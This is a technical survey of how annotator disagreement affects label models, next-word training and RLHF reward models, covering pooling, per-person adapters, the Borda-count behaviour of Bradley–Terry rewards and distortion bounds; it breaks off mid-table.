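The small benefit for familiar annotators came mainly from people whose combination of details was unique in the data. If only one annotator is an Asian man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree, that description identifies him as well as an ID number would. People with common profiles showed no consistent gain. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly learned to recognise individuals. They also mention the possibility that people with rare profiles have had experiences that influence their ratings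 more strongly.

The identification number improved predictions in all five tasks, so these findings don't support the shared-distribution assumption. They suggest that most of the differences between annotators lie within demographic groups. However, all the annotators were from the United States, and differences between countries may be larger.

The evidence is mixed. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic details predicted individual ratings better than annotators' identification numbers did, and the numbers did worse than the text alone. One possible reason is that a number helps little until a model has been trained on enough of that person's ratings.

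### The ecological fallacy

Groups differ, but knowing a person's group hardly helps to predict what that person will say. These two facts are compatible. Inferring how individuals behave from their group's average behavior is a mistake called the ecological fallacy, and a small example shows why the inference fails.

Suppose 100 people from group X and 100 from group Y rate a certain kind of joke, and each person either always or never finds it offensive. Sixty people in group X always do, compared with 40 in group Y. If the groups were alike, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 samples, so a researcher could fairly report that the groups differ.

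But "people in group X find these jokes offensive" is false of 40 of its members. Those 40 are never offended and the other 60 always are, so no member has a 60% chance of being offended. Guessing each person's answer from their group is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing with no information. Guessing from one of the person's earlier answers is right every time, and also knowing their group doesn't improve the guess. The variance of p_i, the probability that person i is offended, is 0.25 over all 200 people. The variance of the two group averages is 0.01, so the groups account for only 4% of the differences between people.

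In the example, knowing a person's group helps by ten percentage points when that person has not answered yet. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues found almost no benefit for new annotators, so the group differences in their data were probably smaller than in the example, or else the model failed to learn which texts those differences apply to.

### Separating difference from error

Annotators can differ consistently without differing in opinion. Some may have a careless habit of answering, as with next words, and some may understand the task differently. Ivey and colleagues read through a set of offensiveness ratings and noticed that some annotators may mark an encouraging remark as offensive because it contains vulgar language, while others may excuse an unkind one because it seems sarcastic. Clearer instructions might remove such a disagreement without changing anyone's values.

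In some tasks, disagreement is mostly error. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) concerns sentences like "she began the book", where the reader must supply a verb such as "reading". Annotators disagreed about what follows from them, but usually only one label was correct. The paper attributes the disagreement to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario, and warns against treating these labels as a range of valid views.

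Inexperience and inattention can't explain all the disagreement, though. Lau and colleagues asked five linguistically trained native speakers whether 219 textbook sentences were odd in meaning or use. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Ivey and colleagues designed NUTMEG, a statistical model, to separate error from differences between groups. It assumes that each group k has one true label, T_ik, for each item i. With probability θ_j, annotator j gives her group's label. Otherwise she "spams", which means that she picks a label from her own fixed distribution, ξ_j, whatever the item. The probability that she gives label a is therefore

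θ_j · [a = T_ik] + (1 − θ_j) · ξ_j(a),

where the bracket equals 1 if a is her group's label and 0 if it isn't. If θ_j is 0.9 and she spams by choosing evenly between two labels, she gives her group's label 95% of the time.

The method checks which annotators dissent together. If several generally reliable members of a group call an email rude when everyone else calls it polite, the model infers that "rude" is that group's label. If only one person calls it rude, and she is often alone in her answers, the model treats her label as spam. Older methods assume one true label for everybody, so they count both cases as error.

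Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group, and five labels per item. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method that assumes one true label per item. NUTMEG also recovered most of the minority's labels, which the older methods increasingly missed as the groups disagreed more often. The test was favourable to NUTMEG because the simulated annotators behaved just as it assumes.

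Recovering a small group's judgements takes many labels per item. With five labels per item, NUTMEG recovered 92% of the minority's labels when the minority made up 30% of annotators. When it made up 10%, reaching the same accuracy took more than 15 labels per item. One reason is that when a group makes up 10% of annotators, 59% of random samples of five annotators include nobody from it.

On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted new annotators' politeness ratings better than models trained on MACE's labels or the original labels. The methods did not differ significantly in predicting offensiveness ratings. Ivey and colleagues take this as a sign that offensiveness ratings in this dataset did not vary systematically between the demographic groups.

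The model's main weakness is that it treats every lasting difference within a group as spam. In the joke example, it would tend to give group X the label "offensive" and count the group's 40 dissenters as unreliable, although they answer as consistently as anyone else. This is a serious problem if most differences between annotators lie within demographic groups, as the results of Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues suggest. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real labels vary for reasons other than group membership, and suggest that researchers could group people by behaviour instead.

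*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) takes this approach and clusters annotators by how much they agree with one another. A cluster can include people of any age or gender. But annotators may agree because they share a view, use the same shortcut or misread the instructions in the same way. A researcher could help distinguish these causes by clarifying the instructions and asking the same people again some weeks later. People with a settled view should give the same answers, while careless annotators should often contradict themselves, and the answers of those who had misread the task should move closer to the others'.

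## What does a language model learn from people who differ?

The evidence so far suggests that different people's answers often follow different distributions. A researcher who trains a language model on their pooled answers ignores those differences, but the model can still learn the pooled distribution correctly.

Suppose that person i completes context c and that the model gives each word w the probability q(w|c). Under the usual cross-entropy loss, −log q(w|c), person i's expected loss is −Σ_w p_i(w|c) log q(w|c). Because q is the same for everyone, averaging over the population simply replaces p_i with the pooled distribution p̄:

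average loss = −Σ_w p̄(w|c) log q(w|c) = H(p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ q).

H(p̄) is the entropy of the pooled distribution, which measures its spread and doesn't depend on the model. KL(p̄ ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p̄ and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore smallest when the model reproduces the pooled distribution, whether or not people are alike.

In both breakfast worlds, the best model assigns "tea" a probability of 0.6 and has an average loss of 0.67. Telling the model who is answering would not reduce this loss in world A, where everyone has the same distribution, but could reduce it to zero in world B, where each person never changes their answer. In general, the largest possible reduction is the average of KL(p_i ‖ p̄) over the population, which is zero only if everyone has the same distribution.

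The shared-distribution assumption is therefore harmless if the goal is for the model to give each next word a probability equal to its share of the population's answers. The annotators must still represent that population, and each should contribute the same number of answers. Someone who supplies ten of the forty answers to a context has a quarter of the influence on what the model learns for that context.

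### Training on forty answers per context

Groot, Lacunes and Ilia tried this with the Provo Corpus and two models that were already old when the paper came out in 2025. They used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters from a family that first appeared in 2023. Mistral's developers had already trained their model to follow instructions.

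For GPT-2, Groot and colleagues used the loss introduced earlier, which weights each word by the share of people who wrote it. For Mistral, they kept the ordinary loss, which treats one word as correct, but made a separate training example from each person's answer. If ten of forty people wrote "closed", the context appeared ten times with "closed" as the correct word. Averaged over the forty examples, the ordinary loss equals the weighted one, so the two methods have the same target.

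They split the data by passage, using 80% of the 55 passages for training and validation and the rest for testing. Each context in a passage contains all the earlier ones, so splitting by context would have put parts of the test passages in the training data. Each participant answered for five passages, so nearly everyone whose answers appear in the test set also supplied answers for training. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can predict a group's answers to new texts, but it doesn't test predictions for people outside that group.

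The table gives the average TVD between each model and people on the test passages, over three training runs.

| Training | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The passages' actual next words | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| The most common answer to each context | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All the answers to each context | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Two halves of the human answers, for comparison | 0.443 | 0.443 |

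Training on all the answers brought both models closer to people, and Mistral closed most of the gap to the human figure. That figure is above zero because each half contains only about twenty answers. Training on the passages themselves made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come just from getting used to the style of the texts.

Training on only the most common answer produced about 90% of this improvement for GPT-2 and 80% for Mistral. Such training can still teach a model to spread its probability over several words, because the most popular word in a context it hasn't seen is uncertain. The models may have learned mainly what sort of word people write in this task, which Smith and Levy showed differs from what authors write. Using every answer added only 0.006 to the gain for GPT-2, about as much as the variation between training runs, but a larger 0.064 for Mistral.

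Before training, Mistral concentrated its probability on very few words. After training, it spread its probability over more words and produced many more of the words that people had written. GPT-2's predictions were already varied, and they became slightly more concentrated after training.

Groot and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on random samples of 1, 2, 4, 16 or 32 answers per context. The results for 16 and 32 were nearly identical, and close to the result for all forty. This makes sense because even one randomly chosen answer per context gives the right loss on average. More answers reduce the noise, but training on roughly 2,000 contexts can already average out much of it.

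### The cost for questions with one right answer

A model that has learned to vary its answers may also vary them on factual questions, where it shouldn't. Groot and colleagues rewrote 55 factual questions as next-word tasks, such as "The first country to invade poland in ww2 was", and sampled forty responses to each. Mistral gave the expected word 59.0% of the time before the extra training and 12.7% afterwards. GPT-2 rarely gave it either before (3.2%) or after (4.1%).

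But Mistral's score had already fallen to 22.9% after training on the passages' actual next words, with one word per context, so more than three quarters of the drop occurred without multiple answers. Training on ordinary prose may have taught Mistral to continue a sentence instead of answering a question, and a word like "the" is a good continuation of "was". Groot and colleagues call these results preliminary.

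Later work suggests that how much this kind of training harms a model's other abilities depends on the model. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained twelve newer models to draw random numbers from mathematical distributions named in the prompt. They compared two methods much like those of Groot and colleagues, one using the full target probabilities and the other using repeated samples. Both typically reduced the error on new kinds of distribution by a factor of two to four, and they worked equally well when given the same number of training steps. Arithmetic usually got worse. On a broader set of tests, however, the score of the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 rose from 0.68 to 0.72, while that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.46 to 0.33 or 0.39, depending on the method.

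The training also made most of the models give more varied responses to requests such as naming a random city. With the first method, the share of distinct responses from the same Qwen3 model rose from 11% to 49%. But Baldelli and colleagues did not compare these responses with people's, and a model can give varied answers without giving each one as often as a population does.

Mistral's poor starting point seems typical of models that have learned to follow instructions. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared such models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with versions that had only learned to predict text. The instruction-following versions were further from the target distributions on all seven datasets, most of which were about human opinions and judgements. Jacobs and Grobol cite four studies, three from 2026, as showing that large language models still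 differ from people in the next words they favour.

### Lorries, trucks and mixed conventions

A model can learn how often people use each word and still write in a way that nobody does. Suppose that half of a population writes "lorry" and "colour", and the other half writes "truck" and "color". In the pooled distribution, each word has a probability of one half. If a model draws each word separately from this distribution, the four combinations are equally likely, so half of its texts will mix the conventions, as in "lorry" with "color", which nobody in the population does.

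The mixing gets worse as texts get longer. With ten such choices, a model that draws each one separately follows a single convention throughout in only about one text in 512. Comparing the model with people one word at a time wouldn't reveal this, because the TVD is 0 for each word, even though it is 0.5 for pairs of words.

The pooled distributions omit the covariance between a person's answers to different contexts, which is also what makes differences between people detectable. Training on whole texts can preserve it, because one person usually wrote both the earlier words and the next one. After "lorry", the best prediction is an average over the people who might have written "lorry":

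P(colour | lorry) = Σ_i P(i | lorry) × p_i(colour).

In the example, everyone who writes "lorry" also writes "colour", so the probability of "colour" after "lorry" is 1. If each half of the population instead follows its own convention 90% of the time, a writer who uses "lorry" has a 90% chance of belonging to the half whose convention includes that word. The probability of "colour" is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.5 for a model that ignores the earlier word. The model can make this prediction from the text alone, without being told who the writer is.

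A model can't learn this link from isolated next-word answers. In the Provo survey, participants saw the passage author's word after each guess, so the context for their next guess contained the author's words rather than their own earlier answers. The training loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each context, and each term depends only on the share of each answer in that context. If those shares were the same, a population in which the "lorry" writers also write "colour" would produce the same training data as one in which the two choices are unrelated, so collecting more answers to each context wouldn't help.

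Such training might even weaken a link that the model has already learned. If a British author writes "lorry" and half of the people who continue the passage write "color", the model will learn to follow "lorry" with "color" half the time. Those probabilities predict the survey correctly, but a model that uses them to write a whole text will mix British and American usage.

If a dataset records who gave each answer, researchers can put several of one person's answers into a single training sequence, as Sorensen and colleagues do in Spectrum Tuning. Each sequence describes a task and then lists answers in random order, often all from the same person. The loss covers only the answers. The model has no information about the person when it predicts the first answer, so its best prediction is the population's distribution. It can then use that person's earlier answers to predict the later ones.

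On multiple-choice tasks that were not in the training data, this training lowered the loss in 14 of 15 comparisons with models that had only learned to predict text. Accuracy was usually about the same, which suggests that those models had already learned from ordinary text to adapt to a person's earlier answers. Sorensen and colleagues also trained models with the loss calculated on only the first answer in each sequence, which is close to training on pooled answers. These models matched population distributions equally well, but their loss on multiple-choice answers that followed earlier ones was about 3% higher.

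### Giving each person a part of the model

Other methods learn separate parameters for each annotator. Researchers have mostly tried them on labelling tasks, because labelling datasets more often record who gave each answer.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) gave each annotator a separate output layer, or head. The heads share one model, BERT, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and each head uses those numbers to predict one annotator's label. Each label in the training data adjusts the shared model and the head assigned to the annotator who gave it. The main test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled as hate speech or not.

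When the 18 heads voted, they predicted the annotators' majority label with an F1 score of 59.5 out of 100, where F1 penalises both missed hate speech and false alarms. A model trained directly on majority labels scored 57.3, and 18 separate models scored 53.5, probably because some annotators had supplied too few labels to train a whole model. Heads can also have too little data. In a second dataset, about emotions, some annotators never used a particular label in the training data, so their heads had no examples of it.

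The comparison with majority labels doesn't show that modelling people separately helps. The majority model was trained without the minority's labels, so the heads may have done better because they were trained on all the labels, not because the labels were separated by person. A fairer comparison would be with a single model trained on every individual label.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *You Are What You Annotate*. They represented each annotator by an embedding that the model learns during training and combines with the text. They also tried a second embedding, the average of learned embeddings for the labels the person had given to other texts, which differs between someone who often answers "negative" and someone who often answers "positive". The model calculates from the text how strongly each embedding should affect the prediction.

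With the best combination of embeddings for each dataset, BERT's accuracy at predicting individual labels rose from 47.1% to 64.6% for sentiment, from 63.0% to 70.0% for emotions and from 75.1% to 76.7% for hate speech. The comparison model had seen the same labels without the annotators' identities, so these gains come from knowing who is answering. Adding the annotator's identification number to the text instead reduced accuracy, although such numbers helped the much larger Llama 3 model in the study by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues.

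Chen and colleagues gave each annotator more parameters still. They trained a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each of the four annotators in VariErr and in their paraphrase dataset. The adapters had to reproduce the annotators' explanations as well as their labels. A second stage, cross-annotator preference optimisation, borrows a method for training on preferences. It takes an item to which two annotators gave the same label, and treats the target annotator's response z⁺ as preferred to the other's response z⁻. The loss is

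−log σ(β[r(z⁺) − r(z⁻)]),

where r(z) is the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since the stage began, σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Lowering the loss makes the target annotator's wording more probable relative to her colleague's. The colleague's response isn't treated as wrong, only as less typical of the target.

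The table shows results on VariErr for a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The classifier takes twenty responses at a time, and its figure is the average probability it gives to the intended annotator. The judge, another language model, picks which of four annotators a single response most resembles. Guessing would score 25% on both.

| Method | Correct label | Classifier | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
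| 50 of the person's annotations and a profile in the prompt | 54.5% | 49.4% | 28.2% |
| One adapter for everyone, with the annotator's number | 63.2% | 31.2% | 26.3% |
| A separate adapter for each person | 63.8% | 84.5% | 30.0% |
| Separate adapters plus the second stage | 62.7% | 86.7% | 32.8% |

Separate adapters made the responses much easier to recognise, but hardly improved the labels. For a small Llama model, the shared adapter predicted labels better than the separate ones, at 57.5% against 51.2%. So in VariErr, the adapters seem to have captured how people explain more than how they judge. One would expect the second stage to have this effect, since both responses in each pair have the same label. Chen and colleagues also gave 50 annotations and a profile to a much larger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters. Without any extra training, it predicted 65.5% of the labels correctly,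 more than any of the small models with adapters.

The methods need different amounts of data from each person, and they differ even more in what they can do for someone new.

| Method | Answers per person in the experiments | What the model can do for a new person |
|---|---|---|
| Separate heads (Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues) | About 4,800 on average for hate speech | Combine the predictions for other people |
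| Embeddings (Deng and colleagues) | Averages of 24 to 2,361, depending on the dataset | Use an embedding that it has not trained on her answers |
| Separate adapters (Chen and colleagues) | 251 to 300 | Little until she has supplied enough annotations for her own adapter |
| Earlier answers in the prompt (Sorensen and colleagues) | Up to 25 in the tests on individuals | Adapt to her answers without further training |

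Deng and colleagues tested their embeddings on people who were not in the training data. Accuracy on the sentiment dataset fell from 43.9% without embeddings to between 37.0% and 40.8% with them, and accuracy on the other four datasets changed by less than two percentage points. An untrained embedding gives the model no information about the person, so it can only make predictions worse. The second kind of embedding might do better if the new person first labelled a few texts, because the researcher could then calculate her average without retraining the model.

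### Between one model for all and one for each

A separate model for each person can fit random variation as if it were a stable trait when she has given only a few answers, while a single model for everyone misses real differences between people. Partial pooling is a compromise in which each person's estimate starts at the population average and moves towards her own answers as she gives more of them.

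Suppose that person i has said "tea" x times in k answers. A simple partially pooled estimate of her probability of saying "tea" is

(x + κp̄) / (k + κ),

where κ works like a number of imaginary answers at the population average. Its best value is the within-person variation divided by the between-person variation:

κ = [average of p_i(1 − p_i)] / Var(p_i).

In world A, κ is infinite and everyone's estimate stays at 0.6. In world B, κ is 0 and one answer from a person is enough to predict all their later answers. World C lies in between: half of the people say "tea" with probability 0.4 and half with probability 0.8, so κ is 0.20 / 0.04 = 5. Someone who says "tea" four times out of four gets an estimate of 7/9, or 0.78, instead of 1. Someone who hasn't answered yet gets 0.6. To estimate κ, a researcher needs more than one answer from at least some people.

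The same idea works for a language model. Let θ be the parameters that everyone shares and δ_i be person i's adjustment to them. Training then minimises

Σ_i [loss on person i's answers with parameters θ + δ_i] + λ Σ_i ‖δ_i‖².

The second term penalises large adjustments. A very large λ gives everyone the same model, and a λ of 0 lets each person's adjustment fit her answers as closely as possible. The researcher can choose λ by checking which value best predicts answers left out of training. Gantt and colleagues' NLI models pulled adjustments towards the average in this way.

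For a new person, the model should average its predictions over the range of people that the person might resemble. Setting δ_i to zero instead predicts the answers of someone with average parameters, which is not the same as the population's average answer. Suppose that half of the people say "yes" with log-odds of 0 and half with log-odds of 4. Their probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74, but someone with the average log-odds of 2 would say "yes" with probability 0.88.

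In 2018, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues tested how well the compromise works in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*. Their models assume that each item has one true label and estimate how annotators depart from it, so the pooling applies to people's patterns of error. They scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to labels left out of training, where values closer to zero are better. Partial pooling did better than complete pooling or separate estimates for each annotator on two datasets. On a small one about word meanings, partial pooling scored −0.63 per item, complete pooling −0.75 and separate estimates −1.19. Most of these annotators were very accurate, so the separate estimates mainly fitted noise. Annotators differed more on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, where partial pooling scored −4.71, separate estimates −4.98 and complete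 pooling −5.93.

Partial pooling did less well on labels from an online game, where it recovered 89% of the correct labels, compared with 94% for separate estimates. A few skilled players supplied most of the labels, and many weaker players supplied the rest. Paun and colleagues suggest that partial pooling did worse here because it assumed a single population clustered around one average.

This happens in world D, where 80% of people say "tea" half the time and 20% always say it. The mean and variance are the same as in world C, so κ is again 5, and someone who says "tea" four times out of four again gets an estimate of 0.78. But in world D there is an 80% chance that this person always says "tea", so the best estimate is 0.90.

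If people fall into distinct groups, a researcher can instead pool answers within each group. *Beyond Majority Voting* clusters annotators by how often they agree, and reports that models of the clusters outperformed both majority-vote models and models of individual annotators. It also notes that modelling clusters takes less computation than training a model for every annotator. A new person would still have to label enough texts to show which cluster she belongs to.

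## What happens when different people's preferences are pooled into one reward?

If 45% of people favour a word, a model that learns from their pooled next-word answers can give that word a probability of 45%. Developers also train chatbots on people's preferences between whole responses. Pooling these preferences can have a more drastic effect, because the training steers the model towards whichever response scores highest.

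The usual way to pool preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to give each response a score, called a reward, that fits these choices. Further training then tunes the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

### One scale for everyone

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(a) is the reward for response a, the probability that an annotator chooses a over b is

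P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The formula has no term for the person who chooses. If 55% of annotators choose a, the fitted difference in reward is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, which implies that every annotator has a 55% chance of choosing a. The formula therefore contains the shared-distribution assumption and treats every disagreement as noise around one common scale.

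Tuning then looks for the distribution over responses, q, that maximises

average reward − λ · KL(q ‖ q₀),

where q₀ is the model's distribution before tuning and λ sets the penalty for moving away from it.

### How the majority's favourite can lose

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and 55% of people rank A over B over C, while the other 45% rank B over C over A. Everyone always chooses the response they rank higher, and researchers collect equally many comparisons of each pair. A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and 55% of those with C, and B wins all of its comparisons with C.

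No single scale can produce these results. A's wins over B and C would put both 0.20 below A, so people should choose B over C half the time, yet everyone prefers B. The best fit is a compromise, with rewards of 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C.

| Comparison | People's choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

B comes first, although a majority prefers A to either of the other two responses. If the language model starts with equal probabilities for all three and λ is 0.1, tuning raises the probability of B to 99.5%. A model trained to reproduce people's first choices would instead give A 55% of the time and B 45%.

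The reason lies in the condition for the best fit. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero for each response a gives

Σ_b P(a over b) = Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where P is now the observed share of choices and the sums run over a's rivals. Each response's fitted win rate must therefore equal its observed win rate, averaged over its rivals. The observed averages are 0.55 for A, 0.725 for B and 0.225 for C. A response with a higher reward always has a higher fitted average, so the rewards must follow the same order.

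This order matches the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. A earns an average of 0.55 × 2 = 1.10 points per voter, B earns 0.55 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45 and C earns 0.45. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that tunes the language model on the choices without a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025).

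The result depends on which responses people compare. Without C, A beats B by 55% to 45% and receives the higher reward. With C included, A would still come first if researchers collected more than 4.5 times as many comparisons of A and B as of each other pair. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) examines a related weakness of the Borda count, whose outcome can change when near-copies of a response are added. In the example, nine interchangeable versions of A would be enough to put A back ahead of B.

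### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the link between reward models and the Borda count for a wider class of problems. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions she received or her mood that day.

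In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on college applications. Most of its customers come from richer families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms poorer students a great deal. Suppose 80% of students lose 0.1 units of benefit from reading about the grant and the other 20% gain 1 unit. The average effect of including the information is a gain of 0.12 units, but 80% of the choices favour leaving it out.

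Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards still rank responses by their average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, and a mild further condition holds. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet these conditions because income affects how much students value one particular response.

They also point out that the Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the three-response example, the people who favour A could pretend to prefer C to B. The average win rates would then be 0.55 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B, so A would come first.

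### When the average is the right target

B's victory may be the right result, since nobody ranks B last, whereas 45% of people rank A last. Whether B serves people better depends on how much they value each response, which we can't infer from their rankings. Both populations below have the rankings from the example.

| Population | Group | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
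| First | 55% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| First | 45% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| First | Average | 0.55 | 0.945 | 0.225 |
| Second | 55% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Second | 45% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Second | Average | 0.91 | 0.505 | 0.405 |

In the first population, B is much better, but a majority vote would pick A. In the second, A is better, yet every comparison has the same result as in the first, so no method could choose correctly in both populations from these data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which response has the highest average value.

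*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* concludes that if one model must serve everybody, the best target is the average reward across types of user, but learning that average requires additional information about the annotators. Standard training may therefore not maximise the average it seems to aim for. *The Sign Estimator* describes the bias as too much influence for weak or uncertain preferences and too little for strong ones. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that a system that caters to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

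### How much welfare can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how bad the problem can get. They assume each person gives each response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses by a Bradley–Terry formula based on their own values, so that person i chooses a over b with probability σ(β(u_i(a) − u_i(b))). The constant β sets how reliably choices follow values. A method's distortion is the highest average value any model could achieve divided by the average value the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest.

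They prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

however many people take part. This is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5. At a β of 5, people choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 more than 99% of the time.

The proof uses a population in which comparisons don't reveal which response has the highest average value. Let β be 5, and suppose that 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special response averages 0.20, and each of the others averages 0.08. But the minority nearly always chooses the special response, while the majority rejects it only 62% of the time, so it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The other responses also tie with one another. With many responses, a method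 can do little better than pick one at random, so it will probably miss the best one.

Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, standard RLHF has a worst-case distortion above this minimum but no higher than its square, which is 6.4 when β is 5. When the tuned model must stay close to the original one, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which most comparisons involve a response that the original model almost never produces. Fitting those comparisons well makes the reward model misjudge two other responses, which are the only ones the tuned model can realistically choose between.

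These are worst cases, so they don't show how much welfare people lose with ordinary chatbots. The exponential result also depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the original model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

### Why a third response helps

One remedy is to identify the types of people in the population. As with single answers to a sentence, one two-way choice per person is generally not enough to identify them. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* with a population in which half of the people have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. Every comparison then splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent.

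For example, suppose a short, a medium and a long response have length scores of −1, 0 and 1. For half of the people, the reward is 2 times the score, and for the other half it is −2 times the score. Across the whole group, each pair of responses splits 50–50. But when people choose the best of all three, those who prefer long responses choose "long" 87% of the time, "medium" 12% and "short" 2%, and the others do the reverse.

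| Choice | Two opposite types | Everyone indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Any pair | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Short, medium or long | 44%, 12%, 44% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

One answer per person can show that people differ here only because of an added assumption about how each individual chooses. In the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula, adding a third response never changes the ratio between one person's probabilities for the other two. If everyone shared the same probabilities, "medium" and "long" would be equally popular among three responses because they are equally popular as a pair. Without that assumption, the earlier finding that one answer per person can't show whether people differ still applies, because the same data could come from people who all have the same habit of avoiding the middle option when they see three.

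Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues, which shows that one choice among three or more responses from each of an unlimited number of people can reveal the full distribution of tastes. The theorem has several conditions:

- Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, such as relevance and style, and choices follow the extended Bradley–Terry formula.
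- The features vary freely enough across responses to separate the effects of the weights.
- The responses people see are unrelated to their tastes.
- Extremely large weights are rare enough for the averages of their powers to determine the distribution.

Even then, a researcher can use the theorem to recover how common each set of tastes is, but not which person has which. A researcher can instead learn one person's weights from their choices between many varied pairs of options, but the number of choices needed grows with the number of features, and realistic reward models have very many features.

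A third option also helps under different assumptions. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) model people's rewards as jointly normal, so people who like one response may also tend to like another. They prove that best-of-three choices can reveal these correlations but two-way choices cannot. However, *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries* shows that one error-free two-way comparison per person is enough when preferences vary along a single dimension, but generally not when they vary along more.

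A forced choice can also hide that someone has no preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split can come from people who consider the responses tied and pick at random. Asking the same people again doesn't reveal these ties, but offering an option such as "no preference" does. They tested their methods only on synthetic data.

### Rewards with a spread

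Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that gives each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. In one version, response a has a mean reward μ_a and a standard deviation s_a, and

P(a over b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s_a marks a response whose reward depends heavily on hidden context.

One experiment tested the method on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model did not receive the annotators' instructions. The test used "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and paired a safe response with a harmful one for each prompt. An ordinary reward model gave the harmful response the higher reward on 25.1% of prompts. A version that predicted a distribution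 of rewards for each response did so on 13.4% when responses were compared by the lowest 1% of their possible rewards. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model.

The improvement came from this cautious way of comparing responses. With average rewards instead, the same model scored the harmful response higher on 32.1% of prompts, more often than the ordinary model did. The disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions, so the test is only indirect evidence about people with different values.

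Two-way choices don't fully determine the spread of rewards either, because doubling every mean and standard deviation in the formula leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses additional, coarse labels of response quality to determine the parameters of a model of this kind. A spread of rewards shows that a response is controversial, but not which users would like it.

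### Rewards for types and for individuals

Chidambaram and colleagues train a separate language model for each type of person without knowing anyone's type in advance. Their method, EM-DPO, alternates between two steps. It first estimates the probability that person i belongs to type k, which is proportional to

η_k × Π_j P_k(choice j of person i),

where η_k is the estimated share of type k in the population and P_k is the probability of the choice under that type's current model. It then retrains each type's model, giving more weight to the people who probably belong to it.

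They tested the method on simulated people who each had one of three personalities and made one choice, picking a phrase that suited them. Types 1 and 2 had opposite tastes. The table shows how often the most suitable of the trained models favoured the phrase that a person of each type chose.

| Training | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
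| Inferred types, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
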